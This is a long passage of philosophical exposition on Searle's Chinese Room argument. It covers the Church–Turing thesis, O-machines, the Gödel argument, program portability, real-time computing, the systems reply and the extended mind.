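Some critics proposed simulating a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron. Searle replies by imagining the man turning valves in a system of water pipes, where each connection corresponds to a synapse, a junction between nerve cells. After he has turned the right valves, the Chinese answers come out at the other end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He concludes that the simulation copies the pattern of neuron firing but leaves out the brain's power to produce mental states.

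Searle points out that a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire will not burn the neighbourhood down, and a simulated rainstorm will not leave anyone drenched. But simulation does reproduce some things. A person who simulates a machine that adds one, starting from eleven, does end up with the numeral for twelve. Functionalists think understanding is like the addition, while Searle thinks it is like the fire. The person's ability to simulate every Turing machine does not help anyone decide between these views.

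Churchland and Churchland reject Searle's argument, though they agree with him that the room does not understand Chinese. They think people know too little about what understanding is for him to conclude that symbol manipulation could never produce it. They also doubted that the conventional programs of the time would ever think, but for other reasons, including how slowly those programs did things that brains do quickly.

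The objection's first premise is also ambiguous, because "mental work" could mean the speaker's answers or the process that produces them. If it means only the answers, the premise is almost trivially true. There are finitely many possible Chinese conversations of up to, say, a million characters, so a Turing machine could in principle contain a list that gives a sensible next reply to each. This would be true however the speaker's brain worked, and even if the speaker thought with an immaterial soul. But a person who looked up replies in such a list would not be reproducing the speaker's mental work. The third step follows only if the process in the speaker's head is computable, which is a claim about brains that needs evidence.

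### What the Church–Turing thesis does not say about minds

Many writers have mistakenly thought that the Church–Turing thesis makes such evidence unnecessary. Copeland, in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, calls this the Church–Turing fallacy and finds it on both sides of the debate. Churchland and Churchland wrote that a standard computer with enough time and memory can compute "any rule-governed input-output function". Searle wrote in 1992 that, by Church's thesis, a computer can simulate anything with "a precise enough characterization as a set of steps", and concluded that it could simulate the brain's operations.

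The Church-Turing thesis is about what a person can calculate by rote with pencil and paper. It implies nothing about processes that no person could carry out that way, which might include some process in the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that even if the mind followed rules and science could explain it, the thesis would not imply that a Turing machine can model it.

Copeland's main example is the O-machine, which Turing described in his 1938 doctoral thesis. It is a Turing machine with an extra part, called an oracle, that answers in a single step questions no Turing machine can answer correctly in every case. One such question is whether a given Turing machine, started on a given tape, will ever stop. Turing did not explain how an oracle might work, and nobody knows whether anyone could build one. But an O-machine follows a finite program one step at a time, so its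 operation can be described precisely as a set of steps, even though no ordinary computer can simulate it.

Searle's argument also has a limit, because the man in the room has to carry out every operation in the program by hand and cannot do what an oracle does. "Any program" in the argument therefore has to mean any program for a Turing machine. Copeland points out that an O-machine's program is just as formal as any other. The Chinese Room is therefore not enough to prove that formal programs in general cannot produce a mind.

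Searle could put an oracle in the room and let the man write questions for it and read its answers. The man would presumably still learn no Chinese. But he would no longer be doing all the work himself, and Harnad thinks the argument fails against any system if the person cannot do everything the system does.

This makes little difference for ordinary computers, which are not O-machines. Piccinini sees little reason to believe that brains have access to the exotic physics that proposed O-machines rely on. Searle's mistake about the thesis does not damage his argument either. He needs the man to be able to run a computer's programs, but he does not need a computer to be able to simulate a brain. If it could not, the case for strong AI would be even weaker.

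Searle's critics lose more, because they can no longer assume without argument that a speaker's mental work is computable. Piccinini explains that the Church–Turing thesis supports only the conditional claim that if the brain computes, in the ordinary mathematical sense, then a Turing machine can compute the same things. Whether the brain computes is a question for neuroscience.

A critic could appeal instead to the much stronger claim that Turing machines can compute the behaviour of every physical system. Piccinini argues that this claim is false as stated, since it fails for genuinely random processes, among others. Even if it were true, it would apply to the weather as much as to the brain, so it could not explain what is special about minds.

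### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that no Turing machine could do everything a human mind does. They start from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It applies to any system of axioms and rules that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, never leads to a contradiction, and allows a machine to check its proofs. Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system, a true arithmetical statement that has no proof in that system.

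A Turing machine that prints mathematical proofs is equivalent to a formal system. In 1961 Lucas argued that, whatever machine someone proposes as a model of the mind, a human can find a statement that the machine cannot prove and see that the statement is true. He concluded that the human mind is not that machine, or any other.

The standard reply is that the person does not see that the statement is true. He can prove only that it is true if the system is consistent, meaning free of contradictions, and the system can prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, he would need to know that the system is consistent. This may be easy for a simple system, but one that captured everything a human mathematician can prove would be enormously complicated, and human mathematicians make mistakes. Perhaps people are Turing machines that cannot prove their own consistency.

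As Copeland describes it, Penrose's version takes account of this. Penrose claims only that mathematicians do not rely on any procedure that they could *know* to be sound, so they may still rely on a sound procedure without being able to know that it is sound. Copeland also notes that Penrose extends the argument to O-machines, then to machines with more powerful oracles, and so on without end. Penrose found this alarming and said he would not blame readers who lost faith in the argument at that point.

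If the Gödel argument worked, it would refute strong AI for a different reason than Searle's. Lucas and Penrose think that people can recognise mathematical truths that are beyond any given program. Searle assumes that the program's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and denies that it understands them.

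## Can the person in the room really run every program?

Searle needs the man in the room to run the same program as a computer, not just match its answers. His argument therefore depends on what counts as the same program and on whether a person with pencil and paper can run every program in that sense.

### Two ways to multiply

In mathematics, a *function* pairs inputs with outputs. For example, multiplication pairs 23 and 47 with 1,081. An *algorithm* is a method for getting from the input to the output. A *program* is an algorithm written as instructions that some kind of machine can carry out.

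Most people would work out 23 × 47 by long multiplication. Seven 23s are 161 and forty 23s are 920, which add up to 1,081. Someone who had never learned the times tables could start from zero and add 23 forty-seven times, getting 23, 46, 69 and eventually 1,081. Both people compute the same function, but the second uses a different algorithm that takes far more work. For two ten-digit numbers, long multiplication takes about a hundred single-digit products and some adding up, while repeated addition takes at least a billion additions.

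*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of bubble sort and merge sort, which produce the same sorted list by different steps. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half and then interleaves the two.

Now suppose a clerk has to do long multiplication on a machine that can only add, so she has to turn every step into additions. To multiply 23 by 47, she adds 23 seven times to get 161. Separately, she adds 23 ten times to get 230. Then she adds 230 to the 161 four times, getting 391, 621, 851 and 1,081. This takes 21 additions instead of the 47 she would need if she only added 23 each time.

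The clerk deals with the 7 and the 4 of 47 separately, as long multiplication requires. But a child using the school method also recalls that seven threes are twenty-one, writes down the 1 and carries the 2. The clerk does nothing like that, and a record of the machine's operations would contain only additions. Whether she is running the same program as the child depends on how much of this detail belongs to the program.

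### Sprevak's objection

The philosopher Mark Sprevak thinks that Searle overlooked this difference. Sprevak (2007), in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, argues that the Church–Turing thesis does not entitle Searle to assume that the room can run any program, and that the assumption is false. In outline:

1. The Church–Turing thesis is about which functions a Turing machine can compute.
2. Two machines can compute the same function by running different programs.
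3. So even if the room can compute every function that any computer can, it may not be able to run every program.
4. In fact, there are programs that it cannot run.
5. Understanding Chinese might consist in running one of those.

If this is right, someone could accept everything Searle says about the man and still believe that understanding consists in running the right program. Filipović (2017), in *Chinese Room and Program Identity*, notes that Sprevak is unusual among the critics because he agrees with Searle that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

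Campero and colleagues quote Sprevak's example of Microsoft Word. A PC keeps values in memory and changes them by following instructions, often in a loop. Sprevak compares it with a computer based on the lambda calculus, the logician Alonzo Church's notation in which computing means rewriting expressions. Such a computer has no loops, instructions or stored variables. It could not run the PC version of Word unchanged, and a new version would have to work "in a radically different way".

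Multiplication again gives a smaller example. A PC could store a running total and repeat the instruction "add 23 to the total" 47 times. A lambda-calculus machine has no stored total to change. It could instead rewrite 23 × 47 as 23 + (23 × 46), then as 23 + (23 + (23 × 45)), and so on, until it had a long chain of 23s to add up.

A programmer could make the two versions more alike, though. The machine could rewrite "0, with 47 to go" as "23, with 46 to go", and that as "46, with 45 to go". The same totals would then appear in the same order as on the PC. So translations can differ in how much of the original program they preserve.

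Sprevak is right that the Church–Turing thesis is the wrong support for Searle's assumption, since it could guarantee only a room with the right outputs. The universal machine is better support because it reproduces another machine's steps as well as its answers. Emulators do the same when they let a new computer play an old console's games by working through the old processor's instructions. A person with the processor's manual and enough paper could work through them too.

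The person is also more adaptable than a PC. He can keep a running total in pencil and erase it each time it changes, or copy out expressions and rewrite them. Searle can have the rule book written in whichever style the program needs. The Word example is about machines with a fixed design, which the man in the room does not really have.

Parallel programs, in which many steps happen at the same moment, are harder for the man in the room, who has to take the steps one at a time. Campero and colleagues write that serial and parallel machines can compute the same functions but cannot use the same methods to do so. In a 1990 article, Searle imagined a gym full of English speakers who carry out a parallel program together. This restores the parallel steps, but nobody in the gym runs the whole program, so Searle can no longer say that he ran it himself and understood nothing.

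### Does simulating a program count as running it?

Someone who shares Sprevak's view could object that an emulator changes the program. Campero and colleagues agree that translating a program for a different kind of machine can add, remove or reorder its steps. If every such change makes it a different program, there are a great many programs the man cannot run.

But a laptop can't run most programs directly either, because they are written in languages that its processor can't carry out until other software translates them. If only direct execution counted as running a program, a program might produce understanding on one kind of chip and stop doing so when an emulator ran it on another, even though every answer stayed the same. That would be an odd view for a supporter of strong AI, since much of strong AI's appeal is that the hardware isn't supposed to matter. According to the Stanford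 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle himself wrote in 2010 that the notion "same implemented program" picks out a class of systems independently of any specific physical realization.

On a looser standard, a faithful step-by-step simulation counts as running the program. The man can then run any program that an ordinary computer can, so Searle's assumption holds.

A theory of understanding might set a standard in between, requiring some features of a program and ignoring the rest. For example, someone might care that the clerk dealt with 7 and 40 separately but not how she got 161. This seems to be the most promising way to develop Sprevak's objection. Its defenders would have to name a feature that matters for understanding and that no person could reproduce on paper.

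They would also have to hold that the method of computation matters. Campero and colleagues distinguish functionalism about which functions a system computes, which they associate with Turing, from functionalism about how it computes them, which they attribute to Sprevak among others. Sprevak's argument doesn't help a functionalist of Turing's kind, because on that view a room that computed the right function would already have everything that mattered.

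Filipović argues that Sprevak can keep his conclusions only if he gives up part of his reply or accepts one of the standard replies to Searle, which would make his own objection depend on that standard reply.

Emulation could raise such a problem. Suppose the program for understanding Chinese runs only on a special machine, and the man simulates this machine by hand. If the simulated machine runs the program, and running the program is enough for understanding, then something in the room understands Chinese. But Sprevak has agreed with Searle that nothing does. If the simulated machine doesn't run the program, Sprevak needs to explain why not, since people ordinarily say that a game on an emulator is running.

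### Fodor on the man in the middle

Searle wrote that, as far as the Chinese was concerned, he was "simply an instantiation of the computer program". Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who did much to develop the idea that thinking is computation, denied this in 1991. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor held that a system instantiates a machine only if the symbols themselves directly cause what happens next.

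In the room, the man sees a Chinese character, looks up the rule, decides to obey it and picks up his pencil, so one character doesn't directly cause another to appear. Fodor concluded that the room does not instantiate the machine that a Chinese speaker's brain instantiates. If so, the man's ignorance of Chinese would be irrelevant to whether that machine understands it.

In reply, Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of all the criticisms of his argument. He took Fodor to be claiming that the man fails to carry out the program's steps precisely because he sets out to do so. Searle added that Fodor had given no argument for this.

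He had a point, because Turing modelled his machines on a person who looks at symbols and writes others down, and by Fodor's definition that person would not be an instance of such a machine. Immediate causes are also hard to find inside a computer, where transistors, wires and the ticks of a clock come between a stored symbol and its effect. Fodor needs to explain why a symbol that acts through a person is not an immediate cause if one that acts through electronic parts is.

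One possible reason is that the man could refuse. Campero and colleagues describe a common requirement that a device which turned 3 and 3 into 9 counts as multiplying only if it would also have given the right answers for other numbers. A man who followed the rules only when he felt like it would fail this test, but a man under Turing's "strict discipline" passes it, because he would have followed a different rule if a different character had come in.

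Fodor could still say that a mind needs symbols that act on each other without anyone's decisions in between. But then he would be requiring a particular kind of cause as well as the right sequence of steps, and Searle always said that a mind needs the right causes.

### Asking the room for the time

Hanoch Ben-Yami (1993), in *A note on the Chinese Room*, points out that the man can't answer a question as simple as "What is the time?" He argues that a genuine Chinese speaker has to be able to answer such questions, so no room can pass for a Chinese speaker by following rules for symbols alone.

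Suppose the man sits idle until someone hands in this question, either at nine in the morning or at three in the afternoon. The characters, the rules and the marks on his paper are the same in both cases. He will therefore give the same answer, however long his rule book is, and it will be wrong at one of the two times.

A Chinese speaker without a watch might not know the time either, and the program could have the man hand out the Chinese for "Sorry, I have no watch". But people have a rough sense of time, so if a visitor asks how long he has been waiting, a speaker can at least tell a minute from a day. An idle man with only rules for symbols would have no basis for a reply.

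The obvious fix is to put a clock above the door of the room, showing the time in Chinese characters. A rule could tell the man to copy the shapes on the box above the door whenever he receives this question. Alternatively, someone outside could push a slip with new shapes under the door every minute. Either way, the man doesn't need to know that the shapes have anything to do with time.

Ben-Yami considers several ways of giving the room the ability to tell the time and concludes that with any of them, the room would understand. This is hard to accept when the room is only given a clock on the wall. The man still knows no Chinese and doesn't know what he has been asked. A speaking clock tells the time to anyone who presses its button, and few people would say that it understands the question. The wall clock does connect some of the symbols to the world outside, and supporters of the robot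 reply think that enough such connections would give the symbols meaning. But that claim needs an argument beyond the room's ability to tell the time.

Still, Ben-Yami noticed that Searle's story leaves out a clock, which ordinary computers have and programs can consult. Searle described a man with rules and batches of paper, but wrote as if the man had everything a computer has.

### Programs that receive input while they run

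The clock is one example of a larger difference between the room and a modern computer. Petters and Jung (2018), in *From the Chinese Room Argument to the Church-Turing Thesis*, compare the man's work to batch jobs on early computers. An operator loaded a program and all its data at the start, left the machine alone, and collected a printout at the end.

Programs now constantly take in new input. A self-driving car has to respond to whatever happens on the road. An operating system, the software that divides a computer's memory and processor among other programs, runs indefinitely and never produces a final answer. Some programs even accept new instructions that change the program itself. People also take in new input while they work. Petters and Jung quote the psychologist Stephen Monsell, who says that a person busy with a task should not look up at every movement, but should look up for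 a sabre-toothed tiger.

Petters and Jung argue that the Church–Turing thesis applies only when a machine receives a fixed string of symbols and turns it into another string. They accept the thesis for such cases and agree with Searle that these programs involve no meaning. But they deny that he can use the thesis to extend his conclusion from Schank's story program to every other kind of program.

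Memory is important once a machine handles more than one input. A machine that keeps no record of earlier questions must answer the same question the same way every time, whereas one that keeps a record can learn. With unlimited memory, a machine can do tasks that no fixed amount would allow, such as matching brackets nested to any depth.

The man can respond to messages that arrive while he is working if a rule tells him to look in a tray by the door after every step. When he finds a slip there, he notes where he stopped and turns to the rules for slips. A processor handles a key press in much the same way, by checking for signals between instructions and saving its place. The man can also keep a record of earlier questions on paper, throw dice if the program needs random numbers, and add new rules to the book if a slip contains them.

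In *We should only look for the Computational Mind*, Petters and Jung (2024) rightly say that the Church–Turing thesis does not prove that a person can run interactive programs. A person can still run them, because they consist of steps that he can carry out. Petters and Jung come close to conceding this. They assume that all the data are digital and that the elementary steps "may indeed be simulated by a Turing machine". They list seven features that Turing machines lack, including interaction, parallel processing and operation in real time, and say that none of these makes any new function computable. In their view, a Turing machine leaves out how steps follow one another in time, how systems interact, and how they get data from the world. They compare Turing's kind of computation to bricks, because a builder can know everything about bricks and still not know how to design a house.

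The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the house understands Chinese. In their earlier paper, Petters and Jung admit that new slips might be just as unintelligible to the man as the old ones. They put more hope in self-reflection. The rule book could include instructions for the man to study his own work and look for patterns, such as which rules tend to occur together and which ones predict that the task is nearly over. They think a kind of meaning could emerge from these patterns, and that people outside could help him connect it to the Chinese characters.

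It is hard to see how the first part would work. A man who discovers that rule 40 usually comes before rule 212 has learned something about the rule book but nothing about hamburgers. With outside help, he might well begin to work out what the characters mean, but he would then be learning Chinese with his own intelligence, as a code-breaker might. Petters and Jung say that this could happen even if the program determined the form of his notes. But the program still wouldn't determine how he interpreted them, and Searle could say that the man understood because he was a clever human being.

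Petters and Jung add in their 2024 paper that self-reflection may need basic operations that Turing machines don't have. They compare two programming languages. In Java, a procedure for whole numbers receives 7 whether it is called with 7 or with 3 + 4, so it can't distinguish the two. In LISP, a procedure can examine the expression itself. This is a real difference between the languages, but it doesn't limit the man in the room. If "3 + 4" is on his paper, he can follow a rule for examining the expression before he does the sum. When his whole program is on the tape, he can follow a rule for inspecting that too.

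### Missing the deadline

The clock and the tray of slips give the man the right kinds of input, but they don't make him any faster. For some programs, correct timing is part of the task. Ritchie and Klein discuss this kind of computing, called *real-time computing*, in *Computing in the nick of time*. Engineers distinguish three kinds of deadline. Missing a hard deadline means the whole system has failed. A result that misses a firm deadline is useless, though the system can tolerate some misses. A result that misses a soft deadline becomes less useful the later it arrives.

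Ritchie and Klein's example is the Atari 2600 version of the video game Pac-Man. Televisions then drew the picture line by line with a moving beam, taking 63.6 microseconds (millionths of a second) per line. The console had no separate memory for the picture, so the program had to change the data for the right half of a line while the beam was drawing the left half. It could do this too early as well as too late, and if it regularly missed these deadlines, nobody could play the game. The programmers had so little time per line that the dots Pac-Man eats came out as rectangles.

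If the man in the room ran this program at one step per second, the beam would draw almost 16,000 lines before he finished his first step. Even if he calculated every signal correctly, the signals would come too late to produce the game.

Ritchie and Klein argue that knowing when to do something is different from reliably doing it then. If the deadline were part of the problem, the man could work out on paper which signal to send and when it was due, but he could still fail to send it on time. They treat timing differently from cost or appearance because an ugly, expensive adding machine still adds correctly, while a console that sends the right signal at the wrong time has not worked correctly.

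Most written questions in Chinese can be answered slowly, as a correspondent might wait a week for a letter. The man can even handle the question about the time if he looks at the clock just before he hands out his answer. But if someone asks the room, in Chinese, to say when a minute has passed, and the man needs ten hours to process the request, his answer will be late however the rules are arranged.

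Another repair is to slow down the clock. It could move forward by one second for every billion steps of the program, and the people outside could slow down their slips to match. Software engineers call this *logical time*. Lohstroh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Time for Reactive Software*, recommend it as a complement to physical time for programs that respond to their surroundings. If the man worked day and night at one step per second, two mouse clicks half a second apart on the slow clock would reach him about 16 years apart, and his program would still correctly treat them as a double-click. But if someone outside asked him the time, his answer would be far off.

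The man can run the program, but only very slowly. His slowness doesn't weaken Searle's argument if understanding Chinese depends only on which steps happen and in what order. But if understanding depends on responding to events in real time, then the man is not doing what a Chinese speaker's brain does, and his failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that a fast computer would lack understanding too.

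A critic who takes the second view seems to concede Searle's point that the program alone is not enough. Ritchie and Klein's account lets the critic avoid this concession, because it treats timing as part of the computation itself. Lohstroh and colleagues similarly treat timing as part of what a program means. Campero and colleagues think this goes against the wording of some definitions of computational functionalism but keeps their spirit. A critic who accepts the broader definition still has to explain why understanding should have deadlines, when people can understand a letter however slowly they read it.

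## Could the person and the paper together understand Chinese?

Most of Searle's critics agree that the man in the room does not understand Chinese, but many of them think that the larger system he is part of does. This system also includes the ledger of rules, the scratch paper and the "data banks" of Chinese symbols. Searle had heard this answer from AI researchers before he published the argument, and he named it the *systems reply*.

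According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Georges Rey compared the man in the room to a computer's central processor. A processor removed from a laptop can't store a letter, but nobody concludes that laptops can't store letters. The comparison suits the person with pencil and paper, who is Turing-complete only together with the paper. If computation produces understanding, it is natural to credit the person and paper together, since both are needed for the computing. This reasoning identifies a candidate but doesn't show that it understands anything.

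### A person and some bits of paper

Searle wrote that he was embarrassed even to answer the systems reply. He found it hard to believe that, when a man does not understand Chinese, the man and "bits of paper" together might. He thought the idea would appeal only to someone "in the grip of an ideology".

The phrase "bits of paper" makes the system sound smaller than it would be. In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland imagines a network that converses in Chinese and has perhaps a million billion connections. If the man needed one number for each connection, and 5,000 numbers fitted on a sheet, his notes would make a stack about 20,000 kilometres high. The paper also affects what he does, because each mark he makes determines which rule he follows next.

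It isn't obvious that a brain should be able to think, either. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block asked whether "a hunk of quivering gray stuff" seems any better suited to having experiences than a group of little men. He added that people know from their own case that brains can have experiences, but have no such knowledge about stranger systems. The room's strangeness is therefore a reason to ask for evidence that it understands, but it does not show that it can't.

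### The cleaner and the company

Copeland objects that Searle's conclusion does not follow from his premise. Searle argues that because handling symbols does not enable the man to understand Chinese, it does not enable the *system* he is part of to understand Chinese. Copeland compares this with arguing that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because Bill, who cleans its offices, has never done so.

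Copeland argues that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show whether the system understands it. This differs slightly from the systems reply, which claims that the system does understand. Copeland thinks that a system running SAM, the Yale story program, would not.

The three-step version of Searle's argument seems to avoid the problem because it applies to anything that runs the program. But it works only if the man runs the program himself rather than just helping to run it.

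Restrepo (2012), in *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room. Part 1*, argues that the man runs the program, rather than the man and the paper together. He points out that an employer in Turing's day could hardly have refused to pay a human computer because the person, pencils and paper had done the sums jointly, and that a lawyer could not get a murderer acquitted by blaming the system of man and gun. Restrepo also dislikes the comparison with a company, because the room has only one worker, and if a company with a single member commits a crime, that member is guilty.

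These examples show that people deserve the wages and the blame for what they do with tools, but not that a person has every ability that the person and the tools have together. Restrepo admits to being troubled by the case of a child who gets full marks in a multiplication test by secretly using a calculator. The child produced the answers but may not understand multiplication. Restrepo wants the question to be about the man because, unlike Searle, he thinks there is good evidence that the man *does* understand Chinese. He promises to set out that evidence in a second article.

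In *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, Robert Damper, a computer scientist at Southampton, objects to the company example for a different reason. He notes that the law creates companies to act in place of individuals, and nothing similar is true of the room. But Copeland's objection doesn't depend on companies. The example could instead be a string quartet, which four musicians can play together but no violinist can play alone.

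### Memorising the room

In his main answer to the systems reply, Searle imagines that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the calculations in his head, and works outdoors. The man still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either, because "the system is just a part of him".

Learning the rules might be easier than carrying them out from memory. Many people know the rules of long multiplication, but very few can multiply two 20-digit numbers without writing anything down, because most people lose track of the figures. If the man works from a small universal machine's table, he has only a couple of dozen lines to learn. But the Chinese program is then on the tape, so he has to remember the entire tape and keep changing it correctly.

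Without paper, the man is a finite automaton and can no longer run every program. This makes no difference to a single conversation, which needs only limited storage, and Chinese speakers understand the language with finite brains too. But it does limit Searle's claim that the man could have any program, because he can no longer take another sheet of paper when he needs one and can run only the programs that fit in his head. A critic could say that understanding Chinese takes a larger program. Block makes the related point that if human beings in general have the full power of Turing machines, their environment must be part of the tape.

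Even in principle, the man could not hold in his head a complete simulation of a brain with as many possible states as his own. His brain would need a different state for each state of the simulated one, or he would confuse two of them. That would use up all his states and leave none to register anything else, such as whether he is hungry or which rule he is looking for. A program for Chinese might need far fewer states, but nobody knows how many.

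Searle could imagine a man with a much larger memory, but his argument relies on readers knowing what this man would and wouldn't understand. Although most people can imagine copying shapes out of a book, Damper argues that nobody knows what it would be like to carry out the whole program in their head, any more than people know what it is like to be a bat. He cites a similar complaint by Douglas Hofstadter, who accused Searle of inviting readers to identify with a non-human whom he "lightly passes off as a human".

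Damper also recalls learning his multiplication tables by rote as a child. The more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt that he understood multiplication, and he asks whether it is so clear that the man outdoors would never understand Chinese. He admits that a child has a teacher who encourages understanding, while nobody tells Searle's man what the symbols are for. The man probably wouldn't learn Chinese, but this is much less certain than it was in the room, even though Searle moved him outdoors to make the argument stronger.

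### Containing a system and being one

Even a man with a perfect memory would only contain the system, because he would also have his English and his childhood memories, which aren't part of the Chinese program. Searle therefore also has to assume that if a person can't understand Chinese, no part of that person can. Copeland calls this the Part-Of principle.

Principles like this are true of some properties and false of others. If a man weighs less than 100 kilograms, so does every part of him. But a man too big to fit through a keyhole has blood cells that would fit. Copeland complains that Searle never explains why the principle should be true of understanding.

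Copeland offers a counterexample in which AI researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his brain, leaving his other abilities intact. The program proves theorems in tense logic, a branch of logic that deals with time. The researchers type in formulas, and the proofs appear on a screen. The man watches but can't follow any of it, so he can't prove the theorems even though part of him can.

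Searle could insist that the man can now prove them, since his brain does. But the man sincerely denies that he can. If we dismiss his denial, we must also dismiss that of the man who has memorised the Chinese program, and Searle's argument depends on believing the second man.

Damper calls the kidnapping wildly implausible, though it is hardly more so than memorising the room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland later suggested a more ordinary example, that parts of the brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, which most cricketers couldn't solve. Searle might reasonably answer that those parts don't *understand* the equations, and that his principle is only about understanding. But Copeland points out that Searle was willing to say that his brain understands English. If a part of a person can understand things, Searle needs an argument that it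 can never understand something the person doesn't.

Critics can't argue in the opposite direction either, because of the same gap. "If a part of him understands Chinese, then he does" is the contrapositive of the Part-Of principle, so anyone who rejects one has to reject the other. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle lists two objections that are easy to confuse. One is that he understands Chinese in the room without knowing it, and the other is that an unconscious subsystem in him does. A critic who says the subsystem understands Chinese can't infer from this that Searle himself does.

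In 1980, Searle wrote that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle-squiggle" comes before "squoggle-squoggle". That is all the *man* knows about the Chinese symbols, but the dispute is about whether the subsystem knows more. Searle added that the Chinese subsystem is just a part of the English one, because the man follows rules written in English. But a console game also depends completely on the emulator that runs it, and the two still have different properties.

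Causey, in *A Critique of Pure Computation*, tries to rule out understanding in any system inside the man by repeating Searle's argument. If someone suggests that a smaller system inside the man understands Chinese, Causey applies the Chinese Room test to that system, then to any system inside it, and so on. He concludes that nothing at any level understands. But the original test had a man who could say that he didn't understand Chinese. Nobody can take the place of a subsystem and report what it is like, so Causey is assuming his conclusion about the systems inside the man.

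### Does the systems reply beg the question?

Searle accused his critics of begging the question, or assuming what they were supposed to prove. As far as he could tell, they thought the system understands only because it had a program and gave the right answers. But his contrast between the English and the Chinese questions was meant to show that this isn't enough for understanding. Copeland agrees that the systems reply begs the question, so he keeps his own objection separate from it.

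Searle also objected that the reply would attribute understanding to too many things. A stomach can be described as processing information, he wrote, so if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand too. Supporters of strong AI can answer that understanding requires the right program, and there is no evidence that stomachs run one for Chinese.

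Searle anticipated this and said that people could treat food as information if they wished. But to interpret digestion as a conversation, they would need a code that translated every meal into a question and the result of digesting it into a sensible answer. Whoever made up the code would be supplying the answers. The people outside the room don't need to make up a code, because they can already read Chinese.

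Searle's opponents make the same charge against him. Churchland and Churchland don't believe that the room understands Chinese, but they approve of critics who insist that it does, because those critics refuse to accept Searle's general principle that syntax isn't enough for semantics. The Churchlands think that principle already contains most of his conclusion.

Supporters of strong AI have the harder task, because they say that the right program *must* produce understanding. To prove this, they need an account of what understanding is and a reason to accept that account besides the system's good answers, since an enormous list of ready-made replies would give good answers too. Searle needs a reason to think that no system of man, rules and paper could understand Chinese, and the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't provide one.

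A more modest form of the systems reply says only that the system *could* understand Chinese, for all Searle has shown. Damper thinks this version already includes Copeland's objection. The modest form doesn't beg the question and is enough to block Searle's refutation, but it gives no reason to believe in strong AI.

### Otto's notebook

Some philosophers accept that paper can be part of a mind, for reasons unrelated to Searle's argument. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that if something outside the head does a job that would count as thinking if it were done inside the head, it is part of the thinking. One of their examples is long multiplication with pen and paper, where some of the operations are done in the brain and the rest on the page.

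Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. His counterpart Inga remembers the address. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. They say the same of Otto, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. If his brain had been the same but the address in the notebook had been on 51st Street, he would have gone there instead.

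The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle's memorising man reverses the case of Otto, who keeps or regains an ability by moving information out of his head and into a notebook. Searle moves the notebooks into his head, so he should gain any ability the larger system had. Since he still doesn't understand Chinese, he concludes that the system never did.

The comparison helps Searle in one way, because critics can't easily say that the system stopped understanding Chinese when the man memorised the rules. Moving information from paper to brain shouldn't matter if it goes on doing the same job. But anyone persuaded by Otto's case can't dismiss as absurd the idea that bits of paper might be part of a mind.

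Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook part of what he believes. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he automatically accepts what he reads there, and he consciously accepted it when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that the last is necessary. The man in the room always consults his rule book, which is always within reach. But he can't accept the information about restaurants in his Chinese notes, and couldn't when he wrote them, because he doesn't know that they are about restaurants. By this test, the notes are not part of what *he* believes.

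Restrepo points out that Otto's notebook extends Otto's own mind and doesn't create a second thinker, and he infers that the man's notes would also belong to the man's mind. But Otto can read his notebook and use it to find the museum, while the man can't use his notes to find a restaurant. If the notes belong to any mind, it is unlikely to be his. Clark and Chalmers's test doesn't help decide whether they belong to another mind, because it only determines how far the beliefs of someone who already has them extend. Clark and Chalmers also allow that experiences may depend only on what happens inside the head, so a paper memory might not be enough if understanding has to be conscious.

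### A stadium, a nation and a gym

Searle's room has only one person in it, so it is easy to mistake him for the whole system. Other writers have imagined computers made of many people, where that mistake is less likely.

The earliest of these stories, "The Game" (1961), appeared 19 years before Searle's article. Its author was the Soviet physicist Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov. *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle’s 1980 discussion* (2018), published by hardproblem.ru, includes an English translation. In the story, a congress of 1,400 young mathematicians gathers in a Moscow stadium for what their professor, Zarubin, calls a purely mathematical game. The players sit in teams and pass binary numbers to their neighbours according to fixed rules. The narrator cuts each number to its first four digits before passing it on, and by the third hour he has handled about 70.

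The next day, Zarubin asks who knows Portuguese, and nobody does. He reads out a Portuguese sentence and the Russian translation the players had produced together, which has one garbled word because someone left early. They had been acting as the parts of a Ural, a Soviet computer. The Georgians were its memory, the Ukrainians had the grammar rules, and the Russians had the dictionary. Zarubin concludes that machines can't think.

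A delegate called Golovin objects that nobody expects a single neuron to have thoughts, because "a thought is the joint product of numerous neurons". This is the systems reply, and Zarubin answers it much as Searle did. He asks whether the air in the stadium was full of "machine superthoughts" that none of the players knew about. The audience applauds, but Zarubin has only made the idea sound silly. In his own game, the players together translated a Portuguese sentence that none of them could have translated alone. That doesn't mean the group understood Portuguese, but Zarubin can't rule it out just by asking the players.

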